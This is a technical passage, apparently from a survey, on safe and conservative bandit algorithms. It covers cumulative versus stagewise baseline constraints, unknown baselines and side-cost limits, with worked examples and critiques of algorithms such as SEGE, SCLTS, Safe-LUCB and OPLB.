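For the running example, this is 250 rounds. A check in every round would require about 167 baseline rounds on the same scale. If the best arm were better than the baseline by only 0.01, the spacing would need to be 2,500 rounds, because the learner would take longer to recover its losses. This fits Garcelon and colleagues' remark that a strong baseline leaves less to gain from the relaxed rule.

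The experiments used 15 checkpoint spacings, from 1 to 20,000 rounds, in runs of 20,000 rounds. The wider the spacing, the closer the regret came to that of unconstrained UCB. Some difference remained even with a single checkpoint at the end, because the learner still estimated the value of its plays pessimistically and rejected some of UCB's choices. On the Jester data, with checkpoints every 5,000 to 12,000 rounds, regret also moved towards the unconstrained level as the spacing grew.

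Their theorem shows that the added regret eventually falls to zero as T increases, but the constants are again very large. With four features, δ = 0.01, α = 0.1, a baseline reward of 0.5 and the other scale factors set to one, the theorem guarantees a reduction only when checkpoints are at least 13 billion rounds apart.

How safe the relaxed rule is depends on the checkpoint schedule. With one checkpoint a year and steady traffic, Zonlex could lose all its revenue for the first five weeks and still comply. The learner also needs information about when the checkpoints will come. Given only a minimum spacing, it can plan for that, and if the spacing is random with a known distribution, it can plan for an unusually short gap. If a checkpoint could come at any moment, it has to satisfy the constraint in every round. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*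 (2021) extends the same test to problems in which the learner adjusts a policy's parameters.

Two different algorithms are called CLUCB2. Kazerouni and colleagues gave the name to an algorithm for a baseline whose reward is unknown. Garcelon and colleagues later used it for their algorithm with the tighter check and wider choice of arms, which assumes that the baseline's reward is known. CLUCB2 in Du and colleagues' comparison table is the later algorithm.

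### When the baseline's reward is unknown

If the learner doesn't know μ0, it doesn't know exactly what the constraint requires. For a multi-armed bandit, Wu and colleagues give the baseline a confidence interval like any other arm and change the check to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}T_i\lambda_i+\lambda_{J}+\big(T_0-(1-\alpha)t\big)\,\theta_0\ \ge\ 0$$

where T_i counts the past plays of arm i, λ_i is its lower bound, J is the proposed arm and θ_0 is the baseline's upper bound. The unknown μ0 affects both what the baseline plays have earned and what the constraint demands, so they first combine the two. If the learner has played the baseline in fewer than (1−α)t rounds, the bracket is negative, and the upper bound gives the worst case. If it has played the baseline more often than that, those plays alone satisfy the constraint, whatever μ0 is.

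While all alternatives have a lower bound of zero, the safety check passes when T₀ is at least (1−α)t, whether or not the learner knows μ0. Not knowing μ0 makes the check stricter later, when the alternatives have to reach (1−α)θ_0. In the idealised run described earlier, Conservative UCB played the baseline about 2,470 times. After that many plays, the baseline's upper bound would still be about 0.57, which raises the required return per exploratory play from 0.45 to about 0.51.

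In Wu and colleagues' theorem, the constant in the main term of the added regret rises from 6 to 7 when μ0 is unknown. For the running example over 10,000 rounds, this raises the bound on that term from 22,900 to about 26,700. The proof contains the same small error as the proof for a known baseline. The simulations are more informative, and in them not knowing μ0 made little difference.

Guaranteeing the reward actually received is harder because a random baseline can itself have a bad round, so Du and colleagues need known positive limits on its reward. Suppose these limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the learner must collect at least 90% of the reward the baseline would actually have produced. Each baseline round then adds at least 0.04 to the learner's margin above that requirement, while a trial with zero reward can reduce it by 0.54. In the worst case, the learner needs 14 baseline rounds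 before its first trial, compared with nine if the baseline's reward is fixed.

For linear rewards, Kazerouni and colleagues consider a baseline whose action can change from round to round. Their check first removes the part of the requirement that fallback rounds meet by themselves. It then adds the lowest credible return of the exploratory actions to α times the lowest credible return of the fallback rounds, and compares the sum with (1−α) times the highest credible return the baseline would have earned in the exploratory rounds. The algorithm also learns from fallback rounds, because the baseline's rewards are no longer known in advance. It needs a lower limit r on the baseline's reward in any round.

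Kazerouni and colleagues describe the regret as having the same rate as with a known baseline. This is true of its growth with the length of the run, but the added regret can be considerably larger. Its bound is now of order

$$\frac{d^2\,\Delta_h}{\alpha^2r^2}$$

up to logarithms, whereas CLUCB's has αr(αr+Δ) in the denominator. With r = 0.5 and a baseline gap of 0.1 in every round, the new denominator is three times smaller at α = 0.1 and 21 times smaller at α = 0.01. In this bound, the best action's advantage no longer helps to pay for exploration.

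### Comparing with the baseline directly

The check of Kazerouni and colleagues can use one set of weights to value the learner's actions and another to value the baseline's. Both sets may be credible, but at most one can be true. Cheng illustrates the problem with two identical actions, whose common mean lies somewhere in an interval. If the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and α = 0.1, separate bounds compare 0.4 with 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the action appears to fall short by 0.14. In fact it must exceed the requirement by at least 0.04, because it earns the same as the baseline. A learner that relied only on separate bounds could therefore reject the baseline itself as unsafe.

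The algorithm that Cheng proposes, Reserve-C4B, puts a bound on the difference that matters for the constraint. If the proposed action has features x and the baseline's action has features b, then the action's contribution to the budget is

$$\langle\theta^*,\,x-(1-\alpha)b\rangle$$

The learner computes the lowest value of this one expression over its confidence ellipsoid, so the same weights apply to both actions. A small example shows the difference. Let the candidate have features (1, 0.1), let the baseline have (1, 0), and let the ellipsoid be a circle of radius u, which means that the learner is equally uncertain in both directions. For α = 0.1,

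$$\text{separate bounds:}\quad u\left(\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}+0.9\right)\approx1.9\,u$$

$$\text{direct bound:}\quad u\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2}\approx0.14\,u$$

The learner subtracts these amounts from its estimate of the contribution. Most of the uncertainty concerns the first weight, which raises or lowers both rewards together, and nine tenths of that uncertainty cancels in the difference. If both weights are estimated at 0.5, the candidate's estimated contribution is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. With separate bounds, the learner can accept the candidate on its own merits only once u is below about 0.05, while with the direct bound a u of 0.7 is enough. Because u shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations, separate bounds need about 180 times as much data here.

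This gain comes entirely from errors that the two estimates share. If the learner already knew the first weight exactly, both methods would subtract 0.1u. In a multi-armed bandit with unrelated arms, the estimates of the candidate and the baseline share no error, so comparing the two directly would not help.

In Cheng's simulations, described earlier, the learner chose from 32 candidates in each round. When its past observations covered a variety of actions and not just the baseline, a learner with separate bounds fell back in 88.2% of rounds and earned 0.8% more than the baseline. Comparing the actions directly reduced fallbacks to 19.4% of rounds and raised the gain to 5.6%. Both learners fixed the value of each play when they made it. A learner that could also revalue its past plays fell back in only 0.5% of rounds and gained 6.1%, about the same as a learner with no safety check.

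Past observations of the baseline alone helped much less, because they contained no information about the features on which the candidates differed. With only these observations, the cautious learner earned just 1.9% more than the baseline, even with revaluation. An unconstrained learner earned 2.7% more but broke the constraint in 16.4% of runs. Caution reduced the gain more when the candidates varied more. In the setting with the widest variation and the same noise, the cautious learner earned 19.8% more than the baseline and the unconstrained one 35.0% more.

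When revaluing past plays, Reserve-C4B keeps the old estimate of its budget if that is higher than the new one. A new confidence ellipsoid doesn't always lie inside the previous one, so a recalculated lower bound can be lower than the old one even though the old one is still valid. Kazerouni and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding any weights that an earlier confidence set ruled out.

With the same past data and budget, the direct check accepts every action that separate bounds would accept. This doesn't guarantee higher reward over a whole run, because a learner that accepts different actions also collects different data. In one example, Cheng let a learner with separate bounds choose among all safe candidates, much as Garcelon and colleagues had done. When the past data covered only the baseline, this change reduced fallbacks from 83.8% to 80.0%, but it also reduced the gain over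 the baseline from about 0.25% to 0.11%.

Cheng proves that Reserve-C4B satisfies the constraint with high probability but gives no bound on its regret. None of the learners with a safety check broke the constraint in the simulations, where rewards were linear and the learners were given the noise level and a limit on the size of the weights. The study didn't cover nonlinear rewards, weights that drift over time, a wrong noise level or live traffic. The learner with separate bounds and revaluation was a simplified version of the algorithm by Kazerouni and colleagues, so the results don't measure how much Reserve-C4B improves on the original.

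## Constraints that hold in every single round

All the safety checks described so far let a learner use reward from other rounds to make up for a low reward in a risky trial. A stagewise constraint doesn't allow this, because every action has to meet the requirement in its own round.

### Why a new arm may never get its first trial

In the running example with α = 0.1, every action must have a mean of at least 0.45. The only guarantee about an untried arm is that its mean isn't negative, so its lower bound is zero. Playing the baseline doesn't raise that bound, because the arms are unrelated. The learner can therefore never try the arm with mean 0.6, and regret grows by 0.1 every round.

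Raising α doesn't help, because even at α = 0.99 the required mean is 0.005, which is still above zero. Under the cumulative constraint, the learner had to wait only 99 rounds before its first trial, even with a strict α of 0.01.

A learner can get around this if it knows something in advance about the arms' values. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, study arms whose rewards are fixed, so that a single play reveals an arm's value. The learner knows the distribution each value was drawn from. In each round, it chooses a lottery over the arms whose expected reward must be at least zero, the reward of a safe arm. In their example, four arms have expected values of 2, 1, −1 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The learner can't play only the third arm, but it can play it with probability ⅔ and the first arm with probability ⅓, because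 the expected reward is then zero.

The learner needs the promising arms to explore the others safely, and it can lose that ability by playing them alone. If it plays the first two arms on their own and both turn out to be negative, which happens in about 0.4% of cases, no lottery that includes either of the other two arms is safe, and the learner has to stay with the safe arm. If any arm turns out to be positive, the learner can use it to try all the rest. For example, it can combine an arm whose reward is 0.5 with the third arm in a lottery, and it then tries the third arm after three rounds on average.

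Lotteries protect people only on average over the draw. In the running example, a lottery that plays an untried arm with probability 0.1 and the baseline otherwise has an expected reward of at least 0.45. As in the A/B test, the visitor who draws the untried arm has no protection. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, illustrate this problem with two treatments, one harmless and moderately effective, the other fully effective but certain to cause harm. If the limit on average risk is 10%, the best lottery gives the harmful treatment to a tenth of all patients, however long the trial runs.

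### When a stagewise guarantee implies a cumulative one

If every action earns at least (1−α) times the baseline's reward, then the total reward is at least (1−α) times the baseline's total. A learner that meets the stagewise constraint in every round therefore meets the cumulative one too, but it can meet the cumulative constraint while violating the stagewise one in some rounds.

The error probabilities need some care. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, define safety separately for each round t, with a probability δ_t that the action falls below the threshold. If δ_t is 0.01 in every round, the learner may break the constraint in as many as 100 of 10,000 rounds on average, and the cumulative guarantee doesn't follow. It does follow if the δ_t add up to no more than δ, because the probability of even one violation is then at most δ. Khezeli and Bitar use

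$$\delta_t=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2t^2}$$

which adds up to exactly δ over an endless run. The stricter probabilities in later rounds are cheap, because the width of a confidence interval grows only with the square root of log(1/δ_t).

These guarantees concern expected reward. *Safety by Design* (2026) limits the realised cost of each round instead, with high probability.

### Small steps away from the baseline

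Khezeli and Bitar have in mind clinical trials in which each action is a mixture of several treatments. The expected reward is linear in the amounts of the treatments, and the set of permitted actions is convex, so any blend of two permitted actions is also permitted. The learner can therefore make a small change to the baseline treatment, which can lower the expected reward only slightly.

Let x_b be the baseline's action, with known expected reward r, and let ζ be a random vector of length 1 whose average is zero. The learner plays the mixed action (1−ρ)x_b + ρζ. If the vector of true weights θ* has a length of at most B, linearity gives

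$$\langle\theta^*,(1-\rho)x_b+\rho\zeta\rangle\ \ge\ (1-\rho)\,r-\rho B$$

This is at least (1−α)r whenever

$$\rho\ \le\ \frac{\alpha r}{B+r}$$

If the baseline's reward varies between r_min and r_max, Moradipari and colleagues use ρ = αr_min/(B + r_max), which is safe in every round.

In their worked example, the baseline's action is (0.6, 0.5) and the true weights are (0.5, 0.4), so the baseline earns 0.5. With α = 0.2 the threshold is 0.4, and with B = 1 the largest safe ρ is 0.1/1.5, or about 0.067. In the worst case the learner must allow for, the mixed action earns 0.467 − 0.067 = 0.4, exactly the threshold. Under the true weights, it earns between 0.42 and 0.51, depending on the direction of ζ.

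Here every patient receives about 93% of the standard treatment plus a small amount of something else, whereas in the lottery one visitor in ten received something entirely untested. The bound on harm depends heavily on the effect being linear in the doses. It no longer holds if two drugs interact or if one becomes toxic above a certain dose.

Small steps also yield little information. Shrinking a step to a fraction ρ of its length shrinks its effect on the reward by the same factor but leaves the noise unchanged, so the information per round is proportional to ρ². In the example, it takes 225 mixed actions to learn as much as from one full-length step.

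A learner under the cumulative constraint could take full-length steps in some rounds and play the baseline in the others. If it takes full steps in a fraction f of rounds, and each step could earn as little as −B, the same inequality applies with f in place of ρ. It can therefore take one full step every 15 rounds, or 15 steps in 225 rounds. Both learners risk the same amount of reward over those rounds, but the stagewise learner gets a fifteenth as much information as the cumulative one.

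### SEGE: safe exploration and greedy exploitation

Khezeli and Bitar's algorithm, SEGE, combines these small steps with a simple greedy rule. In each round it does the following.

1. It estimates the weights by ridge regression and finds the action that would be best if the estimate were exactly right.
2. It plays that action if its lower confidence bound is at or above the threshold and the learner has enough evidence in every direction of the feature space.
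3. Otherwise it plays a mixed action.

The matrix V from the confidence ellipsoid measures how much evidence the learner has in each direction. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is the amount in the direction with the least evidence. SEGE requires λ_min to be at least c√t in round t, for some constant c, because a greedy learner doesn't explore on its own.

The mixed actions improve over time. At first, SEGE adds noise to the baseline's action. Once another action has a lower bound above the baseline's guaranteed reward, SEGE adds noise to the action with the highest lower bound instead. Khezeli and Bitar point out that this action is also easy to compute, whereas finding the action with the highest upper bound in a continuous set is NP-hard in general.

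The regret analysis requires the set of actions to be an ellipsoid. The reward hardly changes near the best point of a curved boundary, so an error in the estimate reduces the reward by only about the square of the error. For example, on a disc of radius 1 with weights of length 1, choosing a direction that is off by 0.1 radians reduces the reward by only 0.005. With λ_min at c√t, the squared error in round t is of order log t/√t, which adds up to order √T log T over T rounds. Keeping λ_min at that level takes on the order of √T rounds of mixed actions. The total expected regret is therefore of order √T log T, which is close to the best possible even without a constraint.

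### SCLTS and SCLUCB: exploring inside a safe set

Moradipari and colleagues replace the greedy rule with two algorithms that explore on their own. Both first compute an estimated safe set, which contains every action whose lower confidence bound is at least (1−α)r. Stage-wise conservative linear Thompson sampling (SCLTS) then applies Thompson sampling within this set, while SCLUCB plays the action in the set with the highest upper confidence bound.

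The usual regret proofs for these methods break down if the safe set leaves out the best action. The learner may then be as optimistic as it likes about the remaining actions and still never find the best one. Moradipari and colleagues therefore work out how much evidence is enough to guarantee that the best action is in the set. If the ellipsoid, with radius β as before, is correct and no feature vector is longer than D, the best action's lower bound is at most 2βD/√λ_min below its true reward. That true reward exceeds the threshold by Δ + αr, where Δ is the baseline gap. The best action is therefore in the safe set once

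$$\lambda_{\min}\ \ge\ \left(\frac{2D\beta}{\Delta+\alpha r}\right)^2$$

Until then, and whenever the safe set is empty, the learner falls back on a mixed action.

This requirement grows much more slowly than SEGE's because β² grows only as log T. Each mixed action adds about ρ²σ² to λ_min, where σ² is the smallest variance of ζ in any direction. The number of fallback rounds is therefore of order log T, compared with √T for SEGE. Increasing T from 10,000 to a million multiplies √T by 10 but log T by only 1.5.

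After the fallback phase, SCLUCB has regret of order d√T log T and SCLTS has regret of order d^{3/2}√T (log T)^{3/2}, up to smaller factors. Unconstrained linear UCB and Thompson sampling have the same growth in T. The proofs also hold for any bounded convex action set that contains the unit ball, so the set need not be an ellipsoid.

The constants are again a problem in the worked example, where the actions form a disc of radius 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best action earns 0.64, so Δ is 0.14 and αr is 0.1. With δ = 0.01 and T = 10,000, β is about 1.7, and λ_min has to reach about 200. Each mixed action adds only 0.0022 to it, so the learner would need about 90,000 fallback rounds. Theorem 3.3 of the paper, which also allows for unlucky draws of ζ, gives a bound of about 245,000 rounds.

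Yet in Moradipari and colleagues' simulation with these parameters, SCLTS moves on to better actions within the first 3,000 rounds. Even if β were 1, its smallest possible value here, the eigenvalue condition would take more than 30,000 rounds to satisfy. The simulated algorithm must therefore have used a weaker condition than the published one. If it had tested only whether the safe set was empty, about 300 rounds would have been enough, because the baseline and its close neighbours soon qualify as safe. Such a learner is still safe, since it plays only actions from the safe set, but the regret proof doesn't cover it.

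### How fallback rounds multiply as α shrinks

Theorem 3.3 bounds the number of fallback rounds by a sum of three terms. For small ρ, and without constants and factors that don't depend on α, the bound has the form

$$\frac{1}{\rho^2}\left[\frac{\beta^2}{(\Delta+\alpha r)^2}+\frac{\beta}{\Delta+\alpha r}+1\right]$$

The first term comes from the eigenvalue condition and the other two from the randomness of ζ. Since ρ is proportional to α, none of them grows faster than

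$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2(\Delta+\alpha r)^2}$$

as α shrinks. With a fixed baseline gap, this is of order α⁻². If the gap is zero, or the learner can't rule out that it is, the order is α⁻⁴. The remark after the theorem gives α⁻⁴ in every case, but the more careful formula in the appendix agrees with the one above.

The corresponding bound for CLUCB, which only has to meet the cumulative constraint, is of order 1/(αr(αr + Δ)). In its dependence on α and Δ, the stagewise bound is the square of the CLUCB bound. The table shows the effect of lowering α from 0.2 to 0.02 in the worked example.

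| Baseline gap | Cumulative bound | Increase | Stagewise bound | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.14 | order α⁻¹ | 16-fold | order α⁻² | 256-fold |
| Δ = 0, or no known lower limit | order α⁻² | 100-fold | order α⁻⁴ | 10,000-fold |

One of the extra factors comes from the small steps, which yield information in proportion to ρ² instead of ρ. The other comes from the stagewise learner's random exploration during its fallback phase. CLUCB explores by playing promising actions, so it loses less per trial as it learns and needs less budget to offset its losses.

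A good baseline also helps less under the stagewise constraint than under the cumulative one, because a mixed action loses ρr on average on top of the baseline gap. Even with an optimal baseline, the bound on the regret added by the stagewise constraint is therefore of order α⁻³, while the cumulative constraint adds none.

Moradipari and colleagues don't prove a matching lower bound, so better algorithms may need far fewer fallback rounds. Their condition requires evidence in every direction, although they note that only the direction of the best action matters.

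The analysis also covers a baseline with an unknown reward. The learner then compares the lowest credible reward of an action with (1−α) times the highest credible reward of the baseline. This multiplies the leading term of the bound by (2−α)², which is always less than four. Bounding the two rewards separately is also what made Cheng's learners so cautious under a cumulative constraint, and comparing the rewards directly might reduce the number of fallbacks here too.

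### Simulations of the stagewise algorithms

Khezeli and Bitar compared SEGE with CLUCB to see how much reward is lost under the stricter guarantee. The actions formed a disc of radius 1. The best action earned 2.4 and the baseline earned 2.24. The threshold was 80% of the baseline's reward, or 1.79, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. In 250 runs, SEGE never played an action below the threshold. CLUCB did so early on, which its cumulative constraint allows.

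SEGE's regret grew faster than CLUCB's at first and slowed down later. The early losses were high because, with ρ = 0.224, a mixed action around the baseline earns about 2.05 on average. It therefore loses 0.35 per round, more than twice the baseline's loss.

Moradipari and colleagues then compared SEGE with their own algorithms, SCLTS and SCLUCB, on random two-dimensional problems, with α = 0.2 and 100 runs. SEGE's regret rose faster in the early rounds and varied widely between problems, while theirs varied little. They attribute the difference to the random sampling in SCLTS. That can't fully explain it, because SCLUCB was just as stable without sampling its weights, and SEGE also adds random noise to its fallback actions. Another likely cause is SEGE's √t requirement, which repeatedly returns it to mixed actions. For SCLTS, a smaller α led to higher regret over 10,000 rounds, as the theory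 predicts.

### Sharing data among several learners

Since small steps give so little information, several learners with similar problems could gain a lot by pooling their data. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) extends SCLUCB to a network of M learners. In each episode, one learner picks an action and all of them repeat it for several rounds while exchanging their observed rewards with their neighbours, until each has a good estimate of the average. Averaging reduces both the noise and the main term of the regret bound by a factor of √M. The repeated actions add a factor that grows with log(MT) and is larger for poorly connected networks.

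The constraint applies only to the average reward across the network. If the baseline earns 0.5 for each of two learners, an action that earns 0.9 for one and nothing for the other averages 0.45 and passes at α = 0.1. The constraint therefore doesn't protect the second learner's users.

Afsharrad and colleagues also conclude that the regret from fallback episodes shrinks in proportion to 1/M, but their lemma doesn't support this. The confidence radius contains fixed terms for regularisation and communication error, which add up to about 3.5 in their experiments. The noise term is below 0.1 even for a single learner, so averaging it away barely changes the radius. The random steps also have to cover every direction, however many learners observe the results.

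Their experiments show the same limit. After 1,000 rounds, the error in the estimated weights was 0.0033 for one learner, 0.0011 for ten, 0.00055 for 100 and 0.00052 for 1,000. The first tenfold increase reduced the error by a factor of about √10, as the theory predicts, but the last had almost no effect. In runs of 20,000 rounds with 100 learners, better-connected networks had lower regret, and the average reward stayed above the threshold in all of them.

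Learners with different tasks can also share data. *Distributed Multi-Task Learning for Stochastic Bandits with Context Distribution and Stage-wise Constraints* (Lin and Moothedath, 2024) assumes that each task depends on some of the features in a common list and that a feature has the same weight in every task that uses it. Each task has its own baseline and constraint, and the learners pool their data through a central server. The bound on combined regret for M tasks is of order d√(MT), compared with dM√T if each learner works alone, so sharing reduces the bound by a factor of ten for 100 tasks.

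A later paper, *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026), allows the tasks to have different weights, provided that all the weight vectors are combinations of the same k directions. Its method has regret of order √(kMT) for M tasks and T rounds. With 100 features, 100 tasks and two shared directions, this is about 700 times smaller than the regret from learning each task separately, ignoring constants.

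The method gives up some protection in return. It plays mixed actions for the first √T rounds, then acts greedily on its estimates without checking a lower bound. Safety in the later rounds depends on a theorem that the estimates will be accurate enough by then. The theorem assumes that the features of the chosen actions follow a standard normal distribution, which Lin and Moothedath acknowledge is restrictive once the learner chooses actions by estimated reward.

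In simulations with 100 tasks, this method and separate copies of SCLTS both met the constraint, but the separate copies had higher regret. Two multi-task methods without a constraint had lower regret but many violations. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the simulations hardly tested whether the greedy phase stays safe when the data are poor. A second test, on film ratings from MovieLens, also produced no violations. All five of its tasks had identical true weights, which is the most favourable case for sharing.

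In film recommendation, the learner may also be unable to leave the baseline, as with separate arms. The fallback action needs a feature vector that is, say, 93% baseline and 7% noise, and the catalogue may not contain such a film. Without blends, a learner that starts with no data can move only to films that closely resemble the baseline. In the worked example, with a baseline reward of 0.5, α = 0.2 and B = 1, a film is certain to be safe if its feature vector lies within 0.1 of the baseline's, and there may be no film that close.

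## Limits on a separate, unknown cost

A stagewise constraint on reward always leaves room for the best action, which earns at least as much as the baseline, while the threshold lies below the baseline. This changes when the limit applies to something other than the reward. A doctor may want the most effective treatment but have to keep a side effect below a set level for every patient. The side effect is then a second linear function of the action x, with its own unknown weights ω*, and the learner must satisfy

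$$\langle\omega^*,x\rangle\le c$$

in every round, where c is a known limit. Regret now compares the learner with the best safe action, the one with the highest expected reward among all actions that respect the limit. The slack of an action is the distance between its expected cost and c.

The best safe action often has no slack, meaning that its cost equals the limit. Suppose that rewards are linear, the action set is convex, and the best safe action lies strictly below the limit. Any small step within the action set would then still be safe, so it can't raise the reward. Because the reward is linear and the set is convex, the action must then be the best in the whole set, even without the limit. So whenever the limit changes which action is best, the best safe action lies exactly on it. This need not hold for separate arms, where the best safe arm may fall below the limit.

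### How a certified dose grows

Suppose a drug's benefit equals its dose x, which is between 0 and 1, and its side effect averages 0.5x. The average side effect must not exceed 0.2, so the best safe dose is 0.4. The learner treats one patient per round and measures the side effect with noise of standard deviation 0.1. At first, the only known bound on the average side effect is 1 per unit of dose, so the largest dose the learner can certify as safe is 0.2.

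After m patients with doses x_1, …, x_m, the standard error of the estimated side effect per unit is 0.1 divided by the square root of the sum of the squared doses. If the learner allows for four standard errors and its estimate is ω̂, the largest dose it can certify is

$$x=\frac{0.2}{\hat\omega+0.4/\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

unless the starting dose of 0.2 is larger. The table shows an idealised run in which the estimate always equals the true value of 0.5.

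| Patients treated | Highest credible side effect per unit | Certified dose | Benefit lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 166 |

The dose rises quickly once it starts to move, because a measurement at 0.4 gives as much information as four at 0.2. The rise then slows, and the dose approaches 0.4 without reaching it. The shortfall after t patients is roughly proportional to 1/√t, so the total loss over T patients grows roughly as √T.

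Slack makes the problem much easier. If the tablets came in doses of at most 0.3, the best safe dose would be 0.3, with an average side effect of 0.15. The learner would certify that dose as safe after about 90 patients and lose nothing from then on, for a total loss of about 4.

*Safety by Design* derives the same kind of starting interval for a limit on the realised cost. Its learner must also allow for the noise in each round, and has only an upper bound on how heavy the noise's tails are.

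When there are several limits, the best safe action is usually at a corner of the safe region, and the loss depends on the corner's shape. *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (2025) uses a measure called sharpness for how far the best action can be from the smaller region that a cautious learner can certify as safe. If uncertainty moves both sides of a corner inwards by 0.01, the corner moves by 0.014 when the sides meet at a right angle and by 0.058 when they meet at 20 degrees.

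### Safe-LUCB and its two regret rates

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, study applications such as electricity pricing, where an operator must always keep the load on the grid within physical limits. Their learner never observes the cost and has to infer it from the reward, which depends on the same unknown weights θ*. An action x has expected reward ⟨θ*, x⟩ and cost ⟨θ*, Mx⟩, where M is a known matrix.

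The Safe-LUCB algorithm has two phases. For the first T′ rounds, it plays random actions from a small region around the zero action. A known upper limit on the length of θ* guarantees that this region is safe. After that, it plays the action with the highest upper confidence bound among those it can certify as safe, as SCLUCB does.

If the learner knows the slack s of the best safe action, it can make the first phase just long enough to be sure of certifying that action as safe. This takes on the order of log T/s² rounds, so halving the slack makes the phase four times as long. Afterwards the learner does as well as one that knew the safe region from the start, and its total regret is of order √T log T.

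If there is no slack, the learner may never certify the best action, but it can play a version scaled down towards zero. After T′ exploratory rounds, its estimates of the cost are off by about 1/√T′, and so is the reward it gives up in each later round. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total regret is

$$T'+\frac{T}{\sqrt{T'}}$$

which is smallest, up to a constant, when T′ is about T^{2/3}. The regret is then also of order T^{2/3}. For a million rounds this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. The same bound applies when there is slack but the learner doesn't know how much.

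The faster √T rate has limited use when the action set is convex. The best safe action then has slack only if it would also be best without the limit, so the rate covers problems in which the limit makes exploration harder but doesn't change which action is best. Amani and colleagues ran their simulations with a finite set of arms, where the limit can change which arm is best even if the best safe arm has slack.

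Amani and colleagues also proposed a variant, GSLUCB, for learners that don't know the slack. It computes a lower confidence bound on the slack as it explores and ends the first phase once that bound shows it has explored enough. In the simulations, GSLUCB did better than the long exploration phase needed for the worst case. They did not prove a better regret rate for it and left open whether any algorithm can improve on T^{2/3} when there is no slack.

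Moradipari and colleagues later adapted SCLUCB to the same constraint. Their version falls back on small random actions until it has enough evidence in every direction, instead of exploring for a fixed time. Its regret is also of order √T log T, but the analysis covers only problems with positive slack, and the learner needs to know the slack to decide when it has enough evidence.

### When the learner can measure the cost

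The learner in the dosing example also had no slack, but its loss grew only with √T. It could measure the side effect, so each time it gave a dose, it learned more about whether that dose was safe. In the setting of Amani and colleagues, playing x gives information about ⟨θ*, x⟩, but the safety of x depends on ⟨θ*, Mx⟩. If M turns every vector by 90 degrees, the learner can repeat an action forever and learn nothing about whether it is safe. Safe-LUCB therefore needs a separate exploration phase.

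In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020), the learner observes a noisy cost after every action and knows one safe action x₀, whose expected cost is below the limit by a known slack s₀. In each round, the learner chooses a probability distribution over actions and draws one from it. The limit applies to the expected cost under that distribution. If the action set is convex, the learner could instead play the distribution's mean action, and every action it played would then have an expected cost within the limit.

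The optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit (OPLB) algorithm uses upper confidence bounds for both rewards and costs, which makes it optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. It chooses the lottery over actions with the highest optimistic reward, subject to its pessimistic cost being within the limit.

The difficulty is again that the learner may not yet be able to certify the best action. OPLB deals with this by making its reward intervals wider than its cost intervals. Suppose the best safe choice is a single action with reward r*, and the learner's ordinary confidence intervals for its reward and cost both have half-width b. Its pessimistic cost is then at most c + 2b. A lottery that plays this action with probability η and x₀ otherwise is certifiably safe if

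$$\eta=\frac{s_0}{s_0+2b}$$

With s₀ = 0.2 and b = 0.05, for instance, η is two thirds. If the learner makes its reward intervals k times as wide, the optimistic reward of this lottery is at least η(r* + (k−1)b). This is no less than r* as long as

$$k\ge1+\frac{2r^*}{s_0}$$

Since rewards are at most 1, k = 1 + 2/s₀ is always enough to make the optimistic estimate of the chosen lottery's reward at least as high as the true reward of the best safe lottery. The usual regret proof for optimistic algorithms then applies, and the regret is of order d√T/s₀ for d features and √(KT)/s₀ for K separate arms. With a limit of 0.2 and a safe action of zero cost, this choice of k makes the reward intervals 11 times as wide as usual.

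The algorithm is also easy to run with separate arms, because an optimal lottery never needs more than two of them. Pacchiano and colleagues tested this version on four arms with mean rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and mean costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. Regret increased as they lowered the cost limit towards the best arm's cost of 0.2, but the learner still stayed within the limit and approached the best possible reward.

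Their lower bound for separate arms is on the order of max(√(KT), 1/s₀²). The 1/s₀² term comes from an arm whose cost is either 2s₀ above the limit or s₀ below it. Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 1/s₀² plays, which lose reward if the cost is above the limit. The theorem is for mean rewards between 0 and 1, but the published proof uses means of up to 4. Rescaling them would change only the constant.

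For four arms, 10,000 rounds and a slack of 0.1, the upper bound is about 2,000 and the lower bound about 200, ignoring constants. The lower bound shows that a small slack adds regret, but not that the effect of the slack has to multiply √T. BudgetFirst and Conservative UCB differed in the same way under the cumulative constraint.

Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) give a more informative multiplier in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, 1 + g₀/s₀, where g₀ is the safe action's shortfall from the best safe reward. They note that every known regret bound for algorithms that never break the limit has a factor of this kind, and they describe it as a consequence of always being safe. In the dosing example, starting from a zero dose gives a shortfall g₀ = 0.4 and slack s₀ = 0.2, so the multiplier is 3. A starting dose of 0.2 halves both the slack and the shortfall, so the multiplier is the same.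 A safe action close to the limit is therefore a serious handicap only if its reward is also low for its cost.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses a variant of this bandit problem to introduce an algorithm for environments with states. It also assumes that the learner starts with a policy whose cost is strictly within the limit.

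### SCLTS with a side constraint

Moradipari and colleagues extend SCLTS to a second quantity that must stay high, such as a patient's liver function. Every action must keep this quantity at or above (1−α)q, where q is its value under the baseline. The learner knows q and measures the quantity, with noise, after every action. It keeps one confidence ellipsoid for the reward and another for the second quantity, and uses Thompson sampling to choose among the actions that the second ellipsoid shows to be safe. When it lacks evidence, it plays the baseline action plus a small random step, as before.

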